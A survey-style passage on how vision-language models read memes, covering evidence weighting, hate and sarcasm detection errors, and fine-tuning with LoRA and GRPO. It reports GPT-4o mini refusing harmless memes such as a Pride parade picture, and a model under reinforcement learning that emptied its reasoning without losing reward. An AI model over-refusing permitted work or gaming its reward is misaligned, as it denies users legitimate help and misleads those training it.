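Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, explain much of this without blind faith. They gave four small open VLMs 2,765 questions, each with a passage that supported one answer and a picture that supported another. To make the sources less reliable, they replaced words in the passage or blurred the picture. They then described a model's preference for the text's answer with a simple formula:

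preference = prior + βₜ × text evidence + βᵥ × picture evidence

Every quantity except the two weights, βₜ and βᵥ, is a log-odds, which is positive when it favours the text's answer and negative when it favours the picture's. The prior is the model's preference when it sees neither source. The researchers estimated the strength of each source by showing it to the model alone, and fitted the weights on cases with at most one degraded source. The formula then accounted for 69% to 86% of the variation in new cases where both were degraded. Under this formula, a model that weights pictures more heavily can still follow the text because the text gives stronger evidence.

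Adding a term that let the text change the picture's effect barely improved the fit, which suggests that the VLMs added up the evidence from each separately. That makes sense when two sources disagree about the colour of the sky, but it would be a poor way to read memes because it fails on examples like the skunk and the tumbleweed. The experiment asked the VLMs to choose between sources, so whether they read memes this way is unknown.

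### When one word decides

*Beyond Accuracy* (Chowdhury, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) examined how four VLMs justified their labels. The models were LLaVA-7B, Qwen2-7B, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, all small and now old. Each labelled 500 memes from the Hateful Memes dataset, half of them hateful, and gave a short reason for each label. The researchers ran the test once with instructions only and once with three worked examples, and read the errors by hand.

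LLaVA and Claude 3 Haiku both labelled a harmless meme containing the word "Jewish" as hateful, and both justifications referred to derogatory language that was not in the meme. Chowdhury and colleagues call this over-sensitivity to keywords and suspect that safety training causes it.

Models make the opposite error on a meme that pairs a picture of a distressed immigrant family with the caption "family trip in Mexico". Qwen2 recognized a border patrol agent and a group of probable immigrants, repeated the caption, and found nothing offensive. Claude 3 Haiku read the meme as describing a family holiday. The cruelty comes from putting a cheerful phrase on a picture of suffering, so a model that judges the phrase alone will miss it.

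With instructions only, Qwen2 caught 34% of the hateful memes and GPT-4o mini caught 51%, both with a precision of about 70%. The prompt may have lowered these recall figures because its only sample answer was "non-hateful", with the reason that the meme "contains no offensive content and appears neutral". Several mistaken justifications closely repeat this wording. The study illustrates each kind of error with one or two memes but does not count how often each occurs.

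Bhaskar and colleagues found the keyword problem in newer models too. The models persistently flagged harmless memes that reply to hate, apparently because these memes contain hostile words and the name of a group. One model, Pixtral, had an accuracy of 65% and a macro-F1 of 0.42 on their test. Two-thirds of the test memes are hateful, so flagging every meme would give 67% and 0.40, and Pixtral must have flagged nearly all of them. GPT-5 mini had a macro-F1 of 0.50, compared with 0.74 on the Hateful Memes dataset. Its score was perhaps lower than expected, even though the researchers chose devices that models were known to mishandle.

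### Refusals triggered by one part

A general-purpose model may also decline to answer. In *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?*, Selvanayagam and Kurti (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o mini 500 memes from the Hateful Memes dataset and asked it to analyse the picture, the text and their interaction before choosing a label. Of the 487 memes they could process, it gave a stock refusal to 144, such as "I'm sorry, I can't assist".

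To find out why GPT-4o mini refused these memes, Selvanayagam and Kurti sent it the picture from each one again, without the separate text and with a neutral request to analyse it. The model refused 72 of the pictures and accepted the other 72. They conclude that separate safety filters for pictures and text stop the model before it can consider the two together. The refused pictures included a photograph of Adolf Hitler, but also a popular meme template of Leonardo DiCaprio laughing, a picture of a Pride parade and a stock photograph of a man in a suit. The refusals they attribute to the text filter include that of a harmless meme captioned "indians evolution after 15august1947", which refers to the date of India's independence.

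There is fairly good evidence that the picture itself contributes to refusals, because the accompanying text cannot fully explain a refusal under a neutral request. The cause could be a filter for hate or a general caution about photographs of people, since all the refused pictures that the paper describes show people.

The evidence for the half attributed to the text is weaker because the researchers never sent the text alone. A refusal that disappears with the neutral request could come from the text, from the combination of text and image, or from the original prompt, which asked about hate. Some refusals might also disappear on a second attempt with nothing changed. The equal split of 72 and 72 therefore does not measure two filters. It is also impossible to tell from the replies whether a separate filter blocked the meme or the model itself refused.

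The two studies of GPT-4o mini also got very different results. Selvanayagam and Kurti's counts imply a recall of 90% and a precision of 52%, although their totals leave it unclear whether refusals count as "hateful". Chowdhury and colleagues found a recall of 51% and a precision of 69%. The samples differ, but the prompts probably matter more, so a claim that a model over-flags or under-flags memes means little without the prompt.

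### The right label for the wrong reason

Accuracy scores can hide these failures because a model can label a meme correctly for the wrong reason. Chowdhury and colleagues describe a racist meme about Black children whose text compares something to a shooting range. GPT-4o mini correctly labelled it hateful, but based its justification on a stock phrase about white people and did not mention the shooting range. LLaVA correctly labelled a misogynistic meme, but quoted as evidence a phrase that does not appear in it, "the most dangerous people on the planet".

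This matters to a moderator because a model that flags the stock phrase will presumably also flag harmless memes that use it, and miss the threat when it is worded differently. Benign confounders expose some of the answers that are correct by luck, since a model that flags a meme for its text alone will also flag the harmless version that pairs the same text with a new picture.

A poor justification is only indirect evidence of how a model chose its label. In the format that Chowdhury and colleagues used, the model gives its label before its reason, so it may be justifying an answer it has already given. Parcalabescu and Frank (2024), in *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, measured how much each input contributed to the output of several VLMs. Text contributed more than the image throughout, but the image contributed significantly more to explanations than to answers.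 A justification full of visual detail can therefore follow a label based mostly on the text, and a model that justifies its label poorly may still have based it on the right features.

### Covering parts of the picture

Researchers can change a meme and check whether the model's label changes, rather than rely on the model's justifications. In an early study of this kind, *Zero shot VLMs for hate meme detection*, Rizwan, Bhaskar and colleagues (2024) took 799 memes that LLaVA-1.5 13B had misclassified and divided each into 5 to 12 regions. They covered one region at a time with white, a method called occlusion, and asked the model to classify the meme again.

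Some false alarms disappeared when the researchers covered an ape or goat shown beside a person, or words such as "girlfriend". Covering a distracting region also let the model catch some hateful memes it had missed. It did not help with many memes whose hate was implicit, such as cheerful pictures of women with text about dishwashing or sandwiches. This fits the idea that the model never related the image to the text, since there was no distraction to remove. Other memes were labeled harmless, but the model called them hateful whatever the researchers covered. The researchers judged many of these labels to be wrong, so some apparent model failures on these datasets are annotation errors.

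The occlusion method has three weaknesses. LLaVA ran at a temperature of 1.0, which makes its answers partly random. If a model changed its answer at random 10% of the time, eight repeated questions would produce at least one change in 57% of cases (1 − 0.9⁸). The prompt also contained the meme's text, so covering the lettering in the image may not have removed the words from the model's input. Finally, occlusion cannot distinguish a reaction to one part of a meme from a reaction to the combination. Covering the skunk in the mean meme would change the answer to harmless whether the model treats any skunk as a sign of meanness or recognizes the insult made by the skunk and the text together.

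### Looking inside the model

All these tests compare inputs with outputs, and different internal processes can produce the same outputs. Barua and colleagues point out that a model that switches to the more convincing source and a model that blends both could show the same gradual shift in preference. Their formula predicts behaviour but does not identify which parts of the network produce it. Similarly, when a model labels an insulting meme "harmless", the answer alone does not show whether the encoder lost a detail, the language model never used it, or the model detected the insult and still gave that answer.

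Researchers have to intervene in the network itself to separate such cases. *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) does this with everyday safety questions instead of memes. In one of its 60 image pairs, the request stays the same while a traffic light changes to red. Three open VLMs judged unsafe images safe 78 times in total, but in 61 of those cases they correctly answered a direct question about the changed detail. A question like "Is the traffic light red?" directs the model to the light, so a correct answer doesn't prove that the model had noticed it unprompted.

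The researchers therefore copied internal states from the run with the safe image into the run with the unsafe one, layer by layer, and recorded when the verdict changed. In early layers, the deciding information was in the changed patch of the image. In middle layers it had moved to the text positions after the image, and in later layers to the last position, where the model produces its answer. When a model detected a hazard but missed its meaning, the information had failed to pass from the image to the text. Strengthening the text's attention to the relevant patches corrected 32 of 59 missed hazards.

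If models handle memes the same way, a model could detect the skunk and still process the compliment as though the skunk were not there. Nobody can tell whether this happens from the label or the justification alone. The hazards in this experiment were also much more obvious than most insults in memes.

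## Why do models misjudge irony and intent?

A model that relates a meme's text to its picture still has to judge whether the poster means it. Models often miss the sarcasm and describe a post literally when asked what it means, but when asked whether a meme is sarcastic or metaphorical, many answer yes almost regardless of the meme. Judging intent is hard partly because the evidence for it can lie outside the image, in the post's title or the opinions of the forum's users.

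### What the poster says and what the poster means

Irony is a gap between what someone says and what they mean. *Beyond the Literal* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cheerful cartoon dog captioned "another great Monday", which a poster uses to complain about work. The paper describes such posts with two feelings, one on the surface and one real. Sarcasm is positive on the surface and negative underneath, so a single sentiment label cannot separate it from sincere enthusiasm. The paper calls it "literal collapse" when a model describes the dog and repeats the caption without recognizing the complaint.

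The irony in the pizza meme from the first section is slightly different, because the poster attributes to managers a question that the poster considers absurd. If someone shares it in a forum for office staff under the title "Management, everyone", they are mocking the idea that pizza counts as a pay rise. If the owner of a small firm shares the same image in a forum for employers under the title "Honestly, yes. Have you seen what lunch costs?", the owner is sincerely endorsing that idea. The title alone doesn't show whether a post is sincere either, since staff who saw "Honestly, yes" in their own forum would probably take it as more sarcasm.

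The odds that a post is sarcastic depend on the forum. If nine in ten members of the staff forum reject the idea, and they are as likely to post "Honestly, yes" in mockery as the others are to post it in earnest, the odds that such a post is sarcastic are nine to one. If the proportions are reversed in the employers' forum, the odds there are one to nine. A model that receives only the image and title has to estimate these proportions.

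Small details within a meme can also change its meaning. Sharma and Patil (2026), in *Small Cues, Big Consequences*, collected 9,895 memes in which a minor detail determines the label for hate, harm or sarcasm, and recorded whether that detail is in the text, the image or both.

### Figurative meaning where there is none

*I Came, I Saw, I Explained* (Zhou, Mohammad and colleagues, 2026) tested whether eight open VLMs from the Aya Vision, Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5-VL families can recognize figurative (non-literal) meaning in memes from three datasets. FigMemes consists of political memes from the "politically incorrect" board of the forum 4chan, labeled for allusion, exaggeration, irony (including sarcasm), anthropomorphism, metaphor and contrast. Memotion 2 has labels for sarcasm, and MET-Meme has labels for metaphor. For each kind of figurative meaning, the model received a definition, answered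 yes or no, and explained its answer.

The models report figurative meaning even where there is none. In one test on FigMemes, the largest model of each family judged all six kinds of figurative meaning at once. The models found 82% to 88% of the labels that annotators had assigned, but only 24% to 28% of the models' own labels were correct. Annotators assigned an average of 0.93 labels per meme, so these percentages imply that the models assigned about three. The annotators found no figurative meaning in 495 memes, but the models agreed on very few of these and usually reported one to three kinds.

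The models did better on those 495 memes when they received only the text or only the picture. Seeing the two together seems to prompt them to look for a hidden meaning, even though the researchers kept the word "meme" out of the instructions.

The scores for individual kinds of figurative meaning support the same conclusion. In Memotion 2, 696 of the 1,500 test memes are sarcastic. A program that labeled every test meme sarcastic would have a precision of 0.464 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.634. The eight models scored between 0.626 and 0.635. In MET-Meme, where half of the test memes are metaphorical, a program that labeled every meme metaphorical would score 0.667, and the models scored between 0.667 and 0.709. A model can reach a similar F1 in other ways, such as by flagging fewer memes with better precision. But it would be odd for eight models to land so close to the always-yes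 score on sarcasm if they could tell sarcastic memes from sincere ones.

The models did somewhat better on irony in FigMemes, where Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored 0.698 and always answering yes would score 0.564. Rewording the task to ask for a score between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no made only a moderate difference, changing the results by at most about four points out of 100. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may over-read memes less.

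### Irony in the words, exaggeration in the picture

Zhou and colleagues also repeated the yes-or-no tests with part of each meme missing. They removed the text by masking the lettering and having another program fill in the background. The table gives F1 scores for Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which had the best average of the eight models.

| | Whole meme | Without text | Without picture |
|---|---|---|---|
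| Irony (FigMemes) | 0.65 | 0.23 | 0.62 |
| Sarcasm (Memotion 2) | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| Metaphor (FigMemes) | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| Metaphor (MET-Meme) | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Contrast (FigMemes) | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Allusion (FigMemes) | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Exaggeration (FigMemes) | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| Anthropomorphism (FigMemes) | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.17 |

For irony and sarcasm, the models depend mostly on the text. For allusion, exaggeration and anthropomorphism, they depend more on the picture, which makes sense at least for anthropomorphism, since a caption rarely mentions that the speaker is a cat. Metaphor suffers when either part is missing. (One passage in the paper gives the opposite result for irony, but the scores and the paper's conclusion agree on the text.)

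The models' irony scores fall surprisingly little without the picture, even though the joke in the Monday example depends partly on the cheerful dog. But these scores reflect what makes a model answer yes, which may differ from what makes a meme ironic. A picture without words contains little evidence of irony, so the model answers yes less often and its recall falls. With the text alone, Qwen2.5-VL-72B scores only slightly above the 0.564 it would get by always answering yes.

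### What people thought of the explanations

Two raters, one of them the paper's first author, scored the models' explanations for 90 memes from 0 to 4 on seven criteria. The explanations covered the text best and the picture less well. Most models scored lowest on correctness, which measured whether the explanation conveyed the poster's intent. Both Aya models and the smallest Gemma averaged below the scale's midpoint of 2 on this criterion. Larger models were not always better. Qwen2.5-VL-72B produced the best labels, but its explanations were better than the 32-billion-parameter version's only in that they made fewer things up.

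Some models' explanations include reasons for wrongly labelling a meme sarcastic. One meme offers sincere encouragement by pairing Success Kid, the well-known picture of a determined baby, with the words "Planning Like A Boss". Gemma 3 12B labelled it sarcastic and wrote that the baby's expression contrasts with how chaotic planning often is. Qwen2.5-VL-72B also labelled it sarcastic, but then wrote in its explanation that the meme contained no sarcasm.

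Models also misread memes about ordinary behaviour. One meme mocks people who spend $1,000 on a phone and then resent paying 99 cents for an app. Half of the models failed to explain it, though understanding the joke requires no obscure knowledge. Another meme shows water spilling before it reaches a glass, as a metaphor for failing to take in information. All the models correctly labelled it metaphorical, but they overlooked the spill and interpreted the picture as showing information being absorbed.

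### Surface questions and questions about intent

The M-QUEST benchmark allows a comparison of how models handle visible content and intent. Of its 609 multiple-choice questions on 307 memes, 307 ask about toxicity and 302 about the other nine dimensions described in the first section. De Giorgis and colleagues tested eight open models on the benchmark without training them on it.

The three Qwen models did best. They answered 80% to 87% of the toxicity questions correctly, compared with about 95% of those on the other nine dimensions. They were close to perfect on what the picture shows and how the scene fits together, but relatively weak on the meme's overall intent. LLaVA-1.5 showed a similar gap at lower scores, with 55% on toxicity and 70% on the other dimensions. Pixtral-12B did better on toxicity (72%) than on the other dimensions (55%). The two oldest models scored below the 25% expected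 from guessing.

The evidence on intent is limited because only 35 questions concern it. Qwen3-VL-8B's score implies about 14 wrong answers across all nine dimensions. The published totals are also slightly inconsistent, since Qwen2.5-VL's overall score, 86.4%, is lower than its score on either part. Small differences between models therefore mean little.

Qwen3-VL-8B also wrote the questions and answers, which should give it an advantage. Human reviewers approved its toxicity question and answer for only 307 of 1,000 memes, and those 307 became the benchmark. Yet when the model was later tested, it missed a fifth of these toxicity questions. It had written them using notes on each meme's text, picture and background, and it presumably needed those notes. The reviewers accepted about three-quarters of the questions on text, picture and scene, but only 40% of those on the community that a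 meme addresses or attacks.

De Giorgis and colleagues describe two failures. In a meme about a camp, the phrase "just for them" ironically presents segregation as a kindness. Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL described the camp as admirably inclusive, while Qwen3-VL, Pixtral and the LLaVA models identified the exclusion. Another meme places offensive text on an unrelated picture of a small marsupial. The Qwen models interpreted the text correctly when asked about it, but when asked about toxicity, they linked the text to the animal's friendly appearance and answered incorrectly.

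### Memes inside their original posts

Most meme datasets contain only images, so a model tested on them is not given the post's title or forum. For *MemeReaCon*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected 1,565 posts from five Reddit communities, keeping each meme with its title, any further text and the top comment, if there was one. Their opening example is a meme about knowing the difference between "stack" and "heap", which programmers recognize as two areas of computer memory but other readers would take to mean two ways of piling things up.

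Ten VLMs were tested on four tasks: deciding whether the post explains the meme or the meme illustrates the post, judging whether the comment agrees with the post and whether it is sincere, explaining how the parts connect, and stating the poster's intent. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on all four. It classified the relation between post and meme correctly in 83.2% of cases and the comment in 71.3%. Its statements of intent scored 44.9 out of 100 on ROUGE-L, which measures how much the wording overlaps with a reference answer.

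Zhao and colleagues interpret the drop from 83.2 to 44.9 as a sign that models recognize surface relations but struggle with intent, but the two numbers measure different things. A person who stated the intent correctly in different words would also score well below 100, and there is no human score for comparison. The ranking of models on the same intent task is more useful, with GPT-4o scoring 28.4 and LLaVA-OneVision-7B 10.9.

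Among the smaller models, 41.7% of errors came from ignoring the post and comments when interpreting the meme, compared with 22.5% among the larger models with stronger reasoning. The larger models more often began with a correct interpretation and lost it as the answer grew longer, which accounted for 32.9% of their errors.

Intent scores fell from 44.9 to 36.4 when the post's text was removed, and to 38.7 when it was replaced with text from a different post. (The paper attributes these results to Qwen2.5-VL, but the starting scores are Gemini 2.5 Pro's.) It is odd that the wrong text lowered scores less than no text, because a person who relied on the title to detect irony would be badly misled by another post's title. The model apparently benefits from having any text at all and uses its meaning less than a person would.

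The models also did worse at stating the poster's intent when the comment was sarcastic. The size of this effect is uncertain because the test's scores are on a different scale from the main results.

MemeReaCon does not directly test the reversal in the pizza example, because it uses different memes for each community it compares. Gemini judged the relation between post and meme correctly in 72% of posts from a programming forum and 86% of posts from general meme forums. That gap could come from a lack of technical knowledge as easily as from a failure to use the context.

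### A model that rates jokes

In December 2026, Antipov reported in *Смешной мем или кринж — ИИ знает лучше вас* (roughly, "Funny meme or cringe: AI knows better than you") that a 72-billion-parameter model had surpassed ordinary people at judging jokes. The research behind the report, *Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist* (Vural, Kukul and colleagues, 2026), concerns cartoons rather than memes. It used *The New Yorker*'s caption contest, in which readers submit captions for a cartoon and vote on them.

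Qwen2.5-VL-72B was trained in three stages. The first used material about writing captions, such as guides and editors' discussions. The second used worked examples that describe the scene, identify what is out of place and explain how a caption makes sense of it. In one cartoon, a giant amoeba occupies an airline seat, and the winning caption is "I don't care if he's single-celled, he should have bought two seats." The third stage rewarded the model for choosing the right caption and for explanations that used relevant details of the picture and met standards of style.

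The table shows accuracy in percent. In the first task, the model picks which of five captions belongs to a cartoon. In the others, it picks which of two captions readers preferred.

| | Matching | Ranking | Top 10 or about 1,000th | 30s or 300s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 20.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Before training | 56.0 | 55.6 | 53.7 | 50.3 |
| After training | 69.3 | 76.1 | 62.6 | 50.9 |
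| OpenAI's o3 | 83.3 | 62.9 | 69.1 | 54.6 |
| Non-experts | 53.0 | 65.6 | 54.7 | 52.3 |
| One expert | 100.0 | 100.0 | 60.0 | 40.0 |

Antipov's headline result is for ranking captions, which is weak evidence of understanding because a model could learn that readers like short captions with wordplay without ever connecting them to the cartoon. Matching captions to cartoons requires that connection, and the trained model does much worse than o3 at this, though it beats o3 at ranking. When both captions in a ranking pair are fairly popular, the trained model does no better than chance. The expert, who surely understood the jokes, agreed with readers on only 40% of those pairs, so predicting an audience's taste and understanding a joke are partly separate skills.

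The training did teach the model something about jokes, since its matching score rose by 13 points. A smaller version with 7 billion parameters also improved from 43% to 75% at choosing the underlying message of two-panel comics from a dataset it had not trained on. But it could still misidentify what an image showed, and in one case it mistook a Viking for the Grim Reaper and based its whole interpretation on that error. Antipov cautions that it is too early to credit such a model with a human sense of humour.

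Correct labels for humour and sarcasm are also weak evidence of understanding, as Liang, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Computational Humor with Multimodal LLMs*. This applies to the fine-tuning gains covered in a later section. More reasoning does not always help. In their tests, the version of Qwen3-VL-8B that reasons at length detected dark humour better than the standard version (66% against 49%) but did worse on MemeQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about memes (38% against 50%).

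### Memes that people disagree about

Some memes are ambiguous to people too, so a model that disagrees with a label is not always wrong. Researchers often measure agreement between annotators with kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The FigMemes annotators had an agreement score of only 0.42, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. For a yes-or-no label that applies to half the memes, that score would mean two people agreeing on 71% of them. Zhou and colleagues also found memes labeled "not sarcastic" for which a model gave a sarcastic interpretation that both of their raters accepted. Some of the models' false alarms are therefore reasonable readings that most of the original annotators did not share.

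Ambiguity cannot explain the whole pattern, though. If the models were merely unsure about unclear memes, they should miss figurative meaning about as often as they invent it. Instead, their errors are mostly inventions. People also do better than models on questions with fixed answers. On MemeQA, people answered 81.9% correctly, while the best of the eleven models that Liang and colleagues tested reached 60.4%. (GPT-4o was the only proprietary one, so the gap may be smaller for current models.)

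As with MemeBench, human scores depend on who takes the test. Liang and colleagues cite a human score of 94% for matching captions to *New Yorker* cartoons, but the non-experts whom Vural and colleagues tested scored 53%.

Annotators seem to disagree much less when they see a meme's context. MemeReaCon's annotators saw the whole post and reached a kappa of 0.81 on the poster's intent and 0.75 on the stance and sincerity of the comment. The comparison with FigMemes is loose, because these annotators were trained doctoral students and worked with different memes and labels. Still, people often agree about what a meme means when they can see where it appeared and what the poster wrote above it, and most tests of VLMs leave that information out.

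## How is a vision-language model fine-tuned on memes?

Researchers fine-tune a general-purpose model on memes by showing it thousands of examples, each paired with the answer it should produce. The answer can be a one-word label such as "hateful". Researchers also train models to give reasons for their labels, which moderators need, but ordinary training on explanations often makes the labels less accurate.

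### Preparing the memes

Researchers often start from existing datasets. For *HarmTrace*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combined 10,662 memes from four datasets, 4,418 of them harmful. Most of the harmful memes they kept from the Hateful Memes dataset attack ethnic, national or religious groups, so they added others about women, LGBTQ people and Covid-19. Some projects pool many more sources, as MemeLens does across languages and tasks.

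Someone then has to define the labels. Li and colleagues call a meme harmful if it directs behaviour such as mockery, stereotyping or threats at a clear target. They exclude ordinary humour, swearing with no particular target, and attacks on criminals or terrorists. A model trained on these labels will learn the same exclusions, even if a platform that uses it disagrees with them.

Two people reviewed each meme, and a third helped settle disagreements. The reviewers started from suggestions by three AI models, which saves work but could sway them. As a check, annotators labelled 200 memes without seeing suggestions, and their agreement with the final annotations averaged 0.827 out of 1.

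Li and colleagues then split the data into 85% for training, 5% for validation (comparing versions of the model during development) and 10% for the final test. Memes need particular care because people copy them with small changes. If one copy lands in the training set and another in the test set, the model can score well from memory. To prevent this, Li and colleagues removed exact duplicates and kept each group of near-duplicates in the same set.

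Each training meme is then paired with an instruction and a target answer. In *ExPO-HM*, Mei, Sun and colleagues (2025) turned the annotation guidelines for the Hateful Memes dataset into a short policy manual. One instruction is to identify which of seven kinds of attack a meme uses, with a one-line definition of each. "Exclusion", for instance, means advocating a group's removal, segregation or marginalization. The target answer lists the kinds that apply, or is "Benign" if none do.

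Training usually makes several passes through the training memes. With too many passes, the model starts to memorize them and does worse on new ones. Mei and colleagues made three passes and kept the checkpoint (a saved version of the model) that did best on the validation memes.

### What the training minimizes

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce the target answer. If x stands for the meme and instruction, and y₁ to yₙ for the tokens of the target, the loss is

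L = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

This is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the whole target answer. Suppose the target is the single token "no". If the model gives it a probability of 0.1, the loss is 2.30, and at 0.8 it is only 0.22. After each small batch of memes, the training program calculates how every trainable weight affects the loss and shifts the weights slightly to lower it. (Retrieval-guided contrastive training works on the model's internal vectors instead, moving memes with the same label closer together.)

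The formula counts every token equally. If the model is trained to output one token for the label and 99 for an explanation, the label contributes only one of the 100 terms, although it may matter most. Li and colleagues had this problem with the few tokens that name a meme's target. When they gave those tokens ten times the weight, the model got the label, the target and the supporting evidence all right for 45.9% of harmful memes, up from 43.2%.

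### LoRA

A VLM has billions of weights, and updating them all takes a lot of memory. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes a weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it:

W′ = W + (α / r) × B × A

If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds 16.8 million weights. With a rank r of 16, A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns, and B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns. Together they hold 2 × 16 × 4,096 = 131,072 weights, or 0.8% as many as W. The constant α sets the strength of the change. B normally starts as all zeros, so the model behaves as before until training begins.

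A reduces the matrix's 4,096 input numbers to 16, and B expands those 16 back to 4,096, so the adapter can change the matrix's output in at most 16 independent directions. A higher rank allows more directions but requires more trainable weights. Li and colleagues and Mei and colleagues both used a rank of 64, which gives 524,288 trainable weights for the same matrix.

### Leaving the image encoder frozen

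Mei and colleagues froze the image encoder, the part of the model that converts an image into patch vectors. Kmainasi, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) also froze the encoder in *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection*, but they updated the language model's own weights instead of using LoRA. A frozen encoder produces the same patch vectors for a meme after training as before.

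The language model can still learn to use those vectors differently. It can learn that a cheerful caption on a picture of suffering is often cruel, or attach a name to a face that the encoder already distinguishes from others. But it cannot recover lettering that the encoder has blurred away, or separate two cartoon characters whose vectors are nearly identical. This limit may matter less than it seems, because the models in the traffic-light experiment described earlier could usually report the detail they had failed to use in their verdicts. The encoder had therefore preserved that detail, and a language model can in principle learn to fix that kind of failure without changes to the encoder.

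*On VLMs for Diverse Tasks in Multimodal Meme Classification* (Gavit, Mazumder and colleagues, May 2025) applies LoRA to different model components but does not show which components matter. The researchers put adapters in all the vision and language layers of three open VLMs. In a fourth, InstructBLIP, they adapted only two kinds of matrix in the attention layers, which mix information between tokens. The table shows the average weighted F1 (out of 100) over seven tasks, including humour, sarcasm, offensiveness and misogyny. Weighted F1 averages the F1 scores of the classes in proportion to their size.

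| | Plain prompt | Best prompt | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | 25.0 | 37.3 | 32.4 |
| Qwen2-VL | 30.0 | 41.5 | 36.9 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 23.9 | 35.8 | 35.1 |
| InstructBLIP | 20.3 | 30.0 | 27.0 |

InstructBLIP gained the least from LoRA, but its narrower adapters may not be the reason, because it is also a different and weaker model. Comparing components would require adapting different parts of the same VLM.

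LoRA always beat the plain prompt but lost to the best prompt, which asked the model to reason in steps and, for the first two models, included worked examples. Gavit and colleagues attribute this shortfall to the small number of weights that LoRA changes. That can't be the whole explanation, because Mei and colleagues also used LoRA, and training on labels alone raised their 7-billion-parameter model's macro-F1 on the Hateful Memes dataset from 59.8 to 75.0. However, their adapters had four times the rank, and they trained for three passes over the data instead of two.

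Gavit and colleagues got their best average, 46.1, by having LLaVA describe each meme step by step and training a small text-only classifier on the descriptions. Putting the meme into words first evidently helped these models.

### Explaining before or after the label

If a model gives the label before the explanation, the explanation can't affect the label. A model that explains first can use its reasoning to choose the label, but if it misreads the meme in its first sentence, the label will probably be wrong too.

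Kmainasi and colleagues combined both orders in one answer, which gives private reasoning first, then the label, then an explanation for the reader. If the reasoning is left empty, the label comes first. Supervised training on this label-first version reached a macro-F1 of 0.77 on the Hateful Memes dataset, and adding the reasoning raised it to 0.78. On Arabic propaganda memes, adding the reasoning raised macro-F1 from 0.51 to 0.54. These gains are small and come from single training runs.

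Other teams found that models classify memes worse when trained to explain them first. In *Learn Before You Judge*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL on three meme datasets, once with labels alone and once with an explanation before each label. Training on labels alone gave higher accuracy in all six comparisons. On the Hateful Memes dataset, accuracy was 72.2% with labels alone and 67.0% with explanations for the smaller model, and 75.6% and 72.0% for the larger one.

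Xu and colleagues attribute this to interference between two goals, writing a good explanation and choosing the right label. This is plausible given the loss formula, since most of the tokens belong to the explanation. A mismatch between training and use may also matter. During training, the label always follows a finished reference explanation, which usually reveals the label, so the model can learn to copy the label from the explanation instead of judging the meme. In use, the model has to write the explanation itself, and a confident misreading then leads to the wrong label. Mei and colleagues did find that models' explanations often named the wrong target or kind of attack.

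### Learning from scored answers

Reinforcement learning does not require a reference explanation. The model writes several answers of its own, a program scores them, and training makes the better ones more probable. All the recent methods that Mei, Li and Kmainasi and their colleagues developed use a version called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares answers to the same question:

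advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model writes these four answers about the hateful meme described earlier, which puts "family trip in Mexico" on a picture of a distressed immigrant family. Each answer gets a reward of 1 if its label is right and 0 if it is wrong. Three are right, so the average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43.

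| Sampled answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| The cheerful caption mocks a suffering family. Hateful. | 1 | +0.58 |
| The caption calls Mexicans lazy. Hateful. | 1 | +0.58 |
| Any mention of Mexico is an insult. Hateful. | 1 | +0.58 |
| A family is enjoying a holiday. Harmless. | 0 | −1.73 |

Training raises the probability of the first three answers, token by token, and lowers that of the fourth. To limit the change, it caps the effect of any single update and penalizes large departures from the original model.

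Only the first answer is right about the meme, but the second and third get the same reward. A yes-or-no reward is therefore a weak training signal for reasoning. It provides no signal when all the answers earn the same reward, because every advantage is then zero.

To handle such ties when scoring how well the answers identify a meme's target, Li and colleagues add an imaginary perfect answer to the group when computing the average and standard deviation. If four answers all score 0.5, adding a score of 1 makes the average 0.6 and the standard deviation 0.2. Each real answer then gets an advantage of −0.5, so training makes all four less likely. This raised the share of fully correct answers from 50.9% to 52.5%.

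GRPO also needs a model that already gives some good answers, because it can only reinforce answers that the model produces. Applied to the untrained model, it raised the same share from 17.6% to only 18.7%, while supervised training alone reached 43.2%.

A model can also exploit the scoring used to train it. Kmainasi and colleagues rewarded a model for the right format, the right label, an explanation of about 100 words and similarity to a reference explanation. The model learned that it could shorten or empty its private reasoning without lowering its score. They then added a reward for reasoning of a minimum length, which can keep the reasoning from disappearing but doesn't measure its quality. This setup reached a macro-F1 of 0.80 on the Hateful Memes dataset.

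In another experiment, the researchers trained the model on 2,000 unlabeled memes, rewarding it for giving the majority label among its own answers. Macro-F1 rose by 1.5 points on the Arabic memes and fell by one point on the Hateful Memes dataset. This method can reinforce a mistake if most of the answers share it.

### ExPO-HM: definitions first, then reasoning

Mei and colleagues designed ExPO-HM, published in October 2025, to make it worthwhile for a model to explain a meme before classifying it. They compare the method to the training of human moderators, who study the rules before they practise.

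The model first learns from the policy manual through supervised training on the kinds of attack and the groups attacked, without seeing explanations. It is then trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. For the first half of GRPO training, it answers only questions about the kind of attack and the group attacked, explaining its reasoning before each answer. In the second half, half of the questions are only about whether the meme is hateful.

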